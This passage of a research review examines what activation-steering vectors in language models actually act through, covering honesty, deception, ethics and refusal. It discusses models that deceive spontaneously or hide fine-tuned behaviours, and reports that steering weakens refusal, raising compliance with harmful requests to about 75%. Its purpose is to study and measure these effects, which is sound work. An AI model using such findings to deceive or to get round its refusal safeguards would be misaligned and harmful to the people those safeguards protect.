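The results are much stronger for honesty. MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with the beliefs it states elsewhere. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

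Herbster and colleagues built their vector from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression to separate honest replies from deflecting ones.

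They then steered in three ways. The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The target and mirror methods change only tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary. If ρ is a token's position along the direction and m is the boundary, the target method moves ρ to a chosen value s. The mirror method adds 2α(m − ρ) to ρ, so it moves tokens more the further they are from the boundary. With m = 0 and α = 1, the mirror method moves a token at −3 to 3 and a token at −1 to 1, and leaves a token at 2 where it is.

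| Steering method | MASK, Llama 3.3 70B | MASK, Qwen3.6-27B | MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 77.1% | 78.8% | about 69% |
| Target | 81.2% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 76.0% | 78.9% |

On Llama, the target method had the highest MASK score but also lost the most accuracy on MMLU's exam questions. Herbster and colleagues trace this loss to ordinary text, which tends to fall on or below the boundary in Llama, so the method steers tokens unrelated to lying. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the method interferes with tasks such as answering a biology question, which involve no dishonesty. In Llama, the axis may separate admitting a mistake from everything else. The accuracy loss can't explain the gain in honesty, though, since on Qwen the target method raised the MASK score by 15 points and lowered MMLU by only about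 0.6.

It is harder to tell what the vector changes. The paired prompts differ only in an instruction, so the vector has the same ambiguity as one from the honesty recipe. Herbster and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens are steered. On their own test scenarios, a judge model rated Llama's honesty at 24 out of 100 after the instruction to deflect and 93 after the instruction to be truthful. Steering every token with the target method, including the prompt, raised the lower score from 24 to 77, but steering only the reply raised it to just 42. Most of the gain therefore came from changing how the model processed the prompt. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering weakens the malicious prompt's influence before the model starts to write.

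A vector that made the model less likely to follow an instruction to lie would raise the MASK score, even if the vector didn't represent honesty. But it can't simply make the model ignore its prompt, because the prompt also describes the mistake that the model has to admit.

AuditBench provides a test without such an instruction. Its models were fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours that they won't confess when asked, and an investigating agent tries to discover them. The agent succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases when it could steer the model with the honesty vector, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. Disobedience to a prompt can't easily explain this difference. A general readiness to confess could, and the 50 training scenarios all involve confession.

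Herbster and colleagues also had models play Among Us, a game in which "impostors" lie to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. They attribute the increase to the impostors' honesty rather than worse play, but the target method also lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the mirror result is better evidence for that explanation. They report no random-direction control for any of these tests.

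The gains on MASK are consistent with the tiny effects on SimpleQA. Steering can help more when a model is withholding a belief it already has, as on MASK, than when it has to produce a fact it may not know, as on SimpleQA.

### Directions that detect truth and steer away from it

Inference-time intervention chooses heads by how well their probes detect truth, and is based on the assumption that pushing towards the "true" side will make answers truer. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that this assumption fails for some heads. They tested truthfulness and four other properties, including wealth-seeking and refusal, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In all 15 combinations of model and property, they found heads whose difference of means detected the property well but suppressed it when added to the activations.

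One head in Qwen separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but when Torop and colleagues added more of its direction, the model's choices became less wealth-seeking. Earlier work had found vectors that steer the model the opposite way on a minority of inputs, but those were mostly vectors that detect the target behavior poorly. The heads Torop and colleagues found detect it well, yet their directions have the opposite effect on average. They selected the three most strongly reversed heads in each combination and confirmed the pattern on new questions, so their results show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

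A thermostat works in a similar way. Its thermometer accurately measures the room's temperature and controls the heating. But if someone warms the thermometer with a hand, the heating switches off, so raising the reading makes the room colder, when a naive observer would expect it to get warmer.

Torop and colleagues found a sign of something like this inside the models. When they pushed a normal head towards the "present" side, later heads that detect the same property also moved towards "present", but pushing a reversed head the same way moved the later heads towards "absent". The average movement of the later heads, measured before the model generated any text, distinguished normal from reversed heads with an AUROC of 0.91. Torop and colleagues treat this as a symptom of the heads' different roles, not as an explanation of them.

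They then corrected inference-time intervention by reversing the push for any head that moved later heads the wrong way. The table shows the share of Gemma's TruthfulQA answers that were truthful, which was 0.71 without steering.

| Goal | Standard intervention | With reversed heads corrected |
|---|---|---|
| More truthful | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Less truthful | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In Gemma, the standard method had no effect when used to make answers more truthful, and made them slightly more truthful when used to do the opposite. This happened because the chosen heads had opposing effects, so the results don't show that Gemma doesn't use these directions. Correcting for this problem helped in 27 of 30 experiments across the three models and five properties, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen.

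### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The best place to read a direction can be the wrong place to find one for steering. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To study instructed deception, the prompt states a fact and tells the model to answer honestly, to invent something false (fabrication) or to leave out what matters (omission). To study spontaneous deception, the prompt gives the model only a motive. For example, while compiling a factory's safety logs, the model learns that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines, and a user then asks about the injury.

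The two kinds overlap. At layer 35, directions calculated from the model's replies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, when chance would give about 0.01. But transfer between them was uneven, and the better source depended on the use:

- **Detection.** A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. In the other direction, the best AUROC was 0.918.
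- **Steering.** On a scale from 0 to 100, subtracting the instructed directions lowered spontaneous omission from 49.7 to 17.4. Subtracting the spontaneous directions lowered instructed omission from 79.9 only to 40.2, while the instructed directions lowered it to 14.3.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on them has to learn something more general. An explicit instruction, on this account, produces a stronger direction. Both explanations are tentative, and the experiment covers only one model.

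The choice of token made an even bigger difference. The next table, which covers only spontaneous deception, compares how well a probe detects deception at each position with the effect of subtracting a direction found there. Without steering, the average scores were 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission.

| Source of the probe or direction | Detection AUROC | Fabrication after steering | Omission after steering |
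|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.604 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| The model's reply | 0.981 | 20.4 | 55.2 |
| Six random directions | – | 4.1 to 10.5 | 44.7 to 59.9 |

A direction taken from the reply detects deception very well, but when Luikham steered along it towards honesty, the fabrication score more than tripled. The judge model still rated those answers as 99% coherent, so broken text doesn't explain the increase. The direction taken from the last token of the prompt worked better for steering, although it is nearly useless for detection.

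A poor detector can still provide a good steering vector. If the scores for honest and deceptive cases are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.604 means that their averages are only about 0.37 standard deviations apart, which is too close to classify individual cases reliably. With enough examples, however, a researcher can still estimate the direction of the difference and scale it as much as steering requires.

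Luikham took the spontaneous scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated an answer and counted how many became honest after steering. The instructed direction made 96.6% of them honest and the spontaneous direction 86.2%, but random directions of the same size, used as a control, also made 35% honest. Without this control, a useless vector would have looked like a partial success. Some of the 35% may not be an effect of steering, because Luikham chose scenarios for their high scores, and some of those scores could have fallen on a second attempt anyway. The contrast with random directions was clearer when Luikham steered towards deception. Adding the instructed direction raised spontaneous fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8, while the random directions left it between 3.9 and 7.3.

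### What a failed or reversed effect means

If steering along a direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or the push may have been the wrong size. Zolfaghari steered along a direction that separated models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers almost perfectly, but any push large enough to change the answers also made the text less fluent. That result is very weak evidence about whether the direction matters. The push may also have been applied at the wrong layer. Herbster and colleagues got their best results on Llama at layer 26 of 80, and steering in very early or late layers worked poorly. Finally, several effects may have cancelled out, as in Gemma.

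Ying and colleagues steered along the general and narrow directions at the same layer and with the same strength, and only the narrow direction helped. This makes the general direction's null result more informative, because it can't be due to a layer where steering never works.

Even a convincing null result from steering counts against only the use standard, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four. The direction could still track truth accurately, coherently and across many subjects. That would be enough for a lie detector, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever even though the fever didn't cause it.

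A reversed effect is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, if the effect is larger than those of random directions. Steering along a direction that the model doesn't use shouldn't change its answers either way. But the reversal doesn't show that the researchers mislabelled the "true" end, because the AUROC already establishes which end goes with true statements.

Whether steering raises or lowers fabrication can depend on its strength. When Luikham subtracted the direction found in the model's replies, fabrication rose from 6.2 to 20.4, but subtracting half as much lowered it to 2.3. The direction can't have represented honesty at one strength and deception at the other. More likely, the larger subtraction moved the activations outside the model's normal range. A reversal at a single strength is therefore weak evidence about what the direction represents.

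A reversal can also come from a mixture of properties. Suppose a direction combines one step of truth with one step of caution, because the true answers in its training data were also more cautious. If a step of truth raises the share of correct answers by 1 point, and a step of caution lowers it by 3 because the model declines to answer, then adding the direction will lower the share by 2 points, even though the direction detects true answers well. The thermostat would produce the same reversal without a second property. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change the model's caution without changing truth.

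## How can one tell what a steering vector acts through?

Researchers usually test a steering vector by comparing the steered model with the same model left unsteered or steered with random vectors. Neither comparison shows which property the vector acts through. Suppose a truthfulness vector raises the share of true answers from 30% to 50%, while random vectors of the same length raise it to 32%. The first comparison shows that the vector has an effect, and the second shows that most vectors of that length would not have the same effect.

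But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to truth, and also to caution, relevance and everything else that might matter, so it controls only for the size of the change to the activations. The remaining 18 points could come entirely from making the model more cautious. To rule that out, researchers need to compare the vector with one built to make the model cautious.

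### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turn this idea into a procedure. They choose two targets that compete, which means that a prompt asking for one raises its score and lowers the other's. Their targets are Kantian deontology, which evaluates acts by the rules behind them, and act utilitarianism, which evaluates acts by how much welfare they produce. They build a vector for each target in the same way, steer the model with each vector, and score every reply for both targets.

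Let Y_K and Y_U be a reply's scores, from 0 to 1, for applying each framework, and let Δ be the change from the unsteered reply. The selectivity of the Kantian vector v_K is how much more it raises the Kantian score than the utilitarian one:

Sel(v_K) = Δ_K(v_K) − Δ_U(v_K)

Specificity instead compares the same score under the two vectors:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Swapping K and U gives the formulas for the utilitarian vector. The test reports the average specificity, which equals the average selectivity because the unsteered scores cancel:

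½[Spec(K) + Spec(U)] = ½[Sel(v_K) + Sel(v_U)]

Suppose both vectors only make the model reason more about ethics in general. The Kantian vector adds 0.20 to both scores, the utilitarian vector adds 0.10 to both, and a random vector adds nothing. Spec(K) is then 0.10 and Spec(U) is −0.10, so their average is 0, whereas comparing the Kantian vector only with the random one would make it look successful. Averaging removes the shared effect even though one vector is stronger, provided that each vector raises both scores by the same amount.

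Failing to find a difference between two vectors doesn't show that they are equivalent, because the experiment may be too small to detect one. Xu and Sun therefore chose a useful margin of 1/12 in advance, which is half a point on their six-point scoring scale. They conclude that a pair falls below this margin only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its average specificity does.

### Interchangeable ethics, distinct tones

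Xu and Sun tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas. They built each vector from the difference between activations after an instruction to apply a framework and those after a neutral request to decide and give reasons.

In one dilemma, a teacher thinks a student may have cheated. OLMo-3-7B's unsteered reply followed the school's policy and scored 0.83 for both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. A prompt asking for Kantian reasoning changed the scores to 1.00 for Kantian and 0 for utilitarian, a selectivity of 1. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83.

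The table shows the results for eight dilemmas that they had not used to build the vectors.

| Model | Selectivity of prompts | Highest upper bound on the vectors' specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All the vector pairs fell below the margin of 0.083, and the main result held on 24 more dilemmas. Another language model judged the replies, but some evidence doesn't depend on a judge. At the stronger of the two settings, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in 5 to 31% of cases.

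These pushes were weak, at a sixth to a half of the average shift that the instructions caused. None of the vectors had a useful effect on its own target in the new dilemmas, and two vectors that do very little will look interchangeable. At twice the instructions' shift, the average specificity was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. Only OLMo's pair reached the margin, but quality fell and both vectors lowered the utilitarian score. The Llama and Qwen results were too uncertain to classify. The vectors are therefore clearly interchangeable only at low strengths.

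The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. At twice the instructions' shift, the tone vectors had an average specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, above the margin in all three models. Each vector moved replies towards its own tone. The test can therefore detect specific steering, which makes the small values for the ethical frameworks more informative.

### Shared and specific parts

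The vectors' geometry helps explain the difference. Any two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d  and  v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the part they share and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the part that distinguishes them. If both vectors have length one and their cosine similarity is c, the length of d is

ρ = √((1 − c)/2)

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90. At a similarity of 0.875, ρ is √0.0625, or 0.25. The two vectors could then be (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25), with s = (0.97, 0) and d = (0, 0.25). The specific part, d, has a quarter of each vector's length and 6.25% of its squared length.

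For small pushes, the average specificity is ρ times the selectivity of a push of the same size along d alone. If that push had a selectivity of 0.20, the two vectors' average specificity would be only 0.05, below the margin. The tone vectors had cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5, so their specific part was 50 to 63% of their length.

Xu and Sun conclude that the shared part mostly represents a request to apply some ethical framework. It resembled the shift produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed framework more than the shift produced by an unrelated paragraph as long as the framework definitions. It also appeared with three other ethical theories.

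Removing the shared part helped only somewhat. Steering along d alone, at d's natural length, had about 10% of the prompts' selectivity, no better than a random push as large as the framework vectors. Larger pushes along d reached 25% to 40% of the prompts' selectivity before quality suffered. An instruction affects the model at every token where it appears, and a push at the end of the prompt doesn't reproduce that.

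The honesty recipe contrasts a request to play "an honest person" with a request to play "a dishonest person", so whatever the two requests share cancels out. A truthfulness vector made by contrasting "answer truthfully" with no special instruction would lack this advantage, and neither contrast removes obedience.

### Different directions can have the same effect

Vectors with a high cosine similarity must have similar effects when the added vectors are small, but a low similarity doesn't show that two vectors have different effects. Suppose a model's output depends on only the first of two numbers in an activation. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

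Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove in general that different steering vectors can have the same effect when the push is small. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect. They also built truthfulness vectors with two methods, difference of means and principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was −0.32 in a Qwen model and 0.08 in a Llama model, yet the two methods' truthfulness scores differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

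The difference in that comparison would also be small if neither vector had much effect. The scores came from a general text classifier with no reference answers, so they may reflect how truthful a reply sounds. The proof is more convincing than this experiment, and it implies that one can't identify a unique "truthfulness direction" from behaviour alone.

Whether two vectors seem interchangeable also depends on what researchers score. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found eleven directions for different kinds of refusal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. When they steered along these directions, refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests differed little from one direction to another. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Similarly,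 one vector could correct false answers and another could replace them with "I don't know". A score that counts both responses as true would not distinguish the two vectors.

### Illustration: a truthfulness vector and three rivals

Xu and Sun did not test truthfulness, but researchers could adapt their method to do so. They would build four vectors by contrasting a neutral instruction with each of four others, which tell the model to answer truthfully, answer confidently, hedge with words such as "probably", or refuse when in doubt. They would then score every reply for all four properties. A refusal would count as true, as it does on TruthfulQA.

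The table gives invented changes in the truth score. Each column assumes that the truthfulness vector acts through a different property.

| Vector added | Acts through truthfulness | Acts through confidence | Acts through hedging | Acts through refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Confidence | +0.02 | +0.19 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Hedging | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
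| Refusal | +0.06 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

The truthfulness vector adds 0.20 in every column, so distinguishing these cases requires comparing it with the rival vectors as well as with an unsteered or random baseline. In the column where it acts through truthfulness, it beats every rival by at least 0.14. In each of the other columns, one rival comes within 0.02 of it. A confidence vector could match the truthfulness vector if the model already leaned towards the true answer on most questions.

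If the truthfulness and confidence vectors have the same effect, we still can't tell which label is right. Both may act through confidence, or the instruction to be confident may have produced a vector that leads the model to give true answers.

The analogy with ethics is also imperfect because truthfulness and hedging can rise together. A prompt for Kantian reasoning lowers the utilitarian score, but a prompt for truthfulness should often make an unsure model hedge more. Suppose the truthfulness vector raises truth by 0.20 and hedging by 0.15, while the hedging vector raises truth by 0.05 and hedging by 0.25. The truthfulness vector's selectivity is only 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, because this measure subtracts hedging even when hedging is appropriate. Its specificity for truth, which subtracts the hedging vector's effect on truth instead, is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 and is more informative.

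Even that comparison could favour whichever vector is stronger. To correct for this, researchers could weaken the hedging vector until it raises hedging by 0.15, as the truthfulness vector does. If its effects shrink in proportion, it then raises truth by 0.03, and the truthfulness vector still has an advantage of 0.17 that hedging can't explain.

Researchers could also choose questions on which pushing towards different targets should give different results. When a model is confidently wrong, a push towards truth should make its answers truer, but a push towards confidence should not. When the model knows the answer, researchers could count refusals as failures, so that a refusal vector lowers the score. For the honesty vectors that raised scores on MASK, an important alternative to test would be a vector for disobeying harmless instructions.

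### Properties that steering should leave alone

A simpler check is to measure properties that should not change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish efficacy, which is whether steering changes its target, from three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated skills.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
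- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unusual or misleading inputs.

Of the twelve earlier steering papers they reviewed, two checked a related behaviour and none checked it on such inputs.

One of their experiments steered models to follow a text in the prompt when the text contradicted what they had memorised. For example, the prompt might state that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. A distracting text might instead name the 1996 winner. The table shows accuracy for a difference-of-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B.

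| Text in the prompt | Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model's memory | Follow the text | 35% | 52% |
| None | Answer from memory | 49% | 48% |
| Distracting | Ignore the text | 46% | 25% |

The first two rows suggest precise control, but the third suggests that the vector acts partly through a tendency to take the answer from whatever text is present. Accuracy with distracting text fell significantly for all five steering methods in all four models, even though the training examples included questions with no accompanying text, which were meant to preserve the models' ability to answer from memory.

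*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses sentences that contrast "honest" with "dishonest" to train an adjustment to the model's weights, instead of adding a fixed vector. Clark tested it on yes-or-no moral dilemmas and on 40 control questions that honesty should not affect. The control questions covered mathematics and arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour.

Clark's main score, Steering F1, penalises changed answers to control questions. Its core combines

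precision = net / (net + control flips)  and  recall = net / target questions

where "net" is the number of honesty answers that flip in the intended direction minus the number that flip the wrong way, or zero if that is negative. Suppose 30% of honesty answers flip correctly, 5% flip wrongly and 25% of control answers flip. Using these rates, net is 25%, precision is 0.50 and recall is 0.25. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is then 0.33. The full score also adjusts for the model's confidence and for weak effects.

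On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO had an F1 score of 31.2 out of 100, compared with 4.5 for simple prompts. But it flipped 47.0% of the control answers and only 29.9% of the honesty answers. Some control answers may flip easily because the model has no strong preference, but the result is still poor evidence that the method acts specifically on honesty. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, going from the negative to the positive setting raised the honesty score by 0.8, the mathematics score by 1.0 and the preference score by 1.6. The F1 score alone would not show these effects on the controls, so researchers should report the control results separately.

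### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector could also act through refusal, which is more closely related to honesty than the control questions about colours are. Declining to answer can affect both truthfulness and safety. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA to obtain a hallucination direction, then steered the model away from it. The table shows the model's accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that it complied with.

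| Strength away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came at steering strengths that also weakened refusal. Inference-time intervention increased harmful compliance too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that many of the attention heads that support false answers also support refusal, and that disabling 20 of the shared heads made the model refuse less. This shows that those heads matter for refusal, but not that the gain in truthfulness depends on reduced refusal. A direct test would be to steer with a vector built only to reduce refusal. If that raised TruthfulQA accuracy by as much, the "truthfulness" direction might only make the model less reluctant to answer.

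Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a side effect in the opposite direction. They added a hallucination vector while fine-tuning models on data that encourages hallucination, then removed the vector for testing. The vector is meant to supply the unwanted trait during training, so that fine-tuning doesn't build the trait into the weights.

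At the highest strength, compliance with harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, while the hallucination score was still 77.3%. Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions and the coherence of the text barely changed, so the usual checks would not have revealed the drop in compliance. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data without the vector seems to have weakened refusal, and the vector may mostly have prevented this. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but compliance fell by a large amount in all three models they tested.

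A vector's overlap with a refusal direction can help predict such side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination in six models. In five of the models, a vector's cosine similarity to a refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vector changed the success of one type of attack on the model's safeguards.

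But removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced its average effect on attack success by only about 15 to 25% in those five models. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part. A truthfulness vector could therefore be perpendicular to a known refusal direction and still act through refusal, so researchers need to measure refusals as well as the angle between the two directions.
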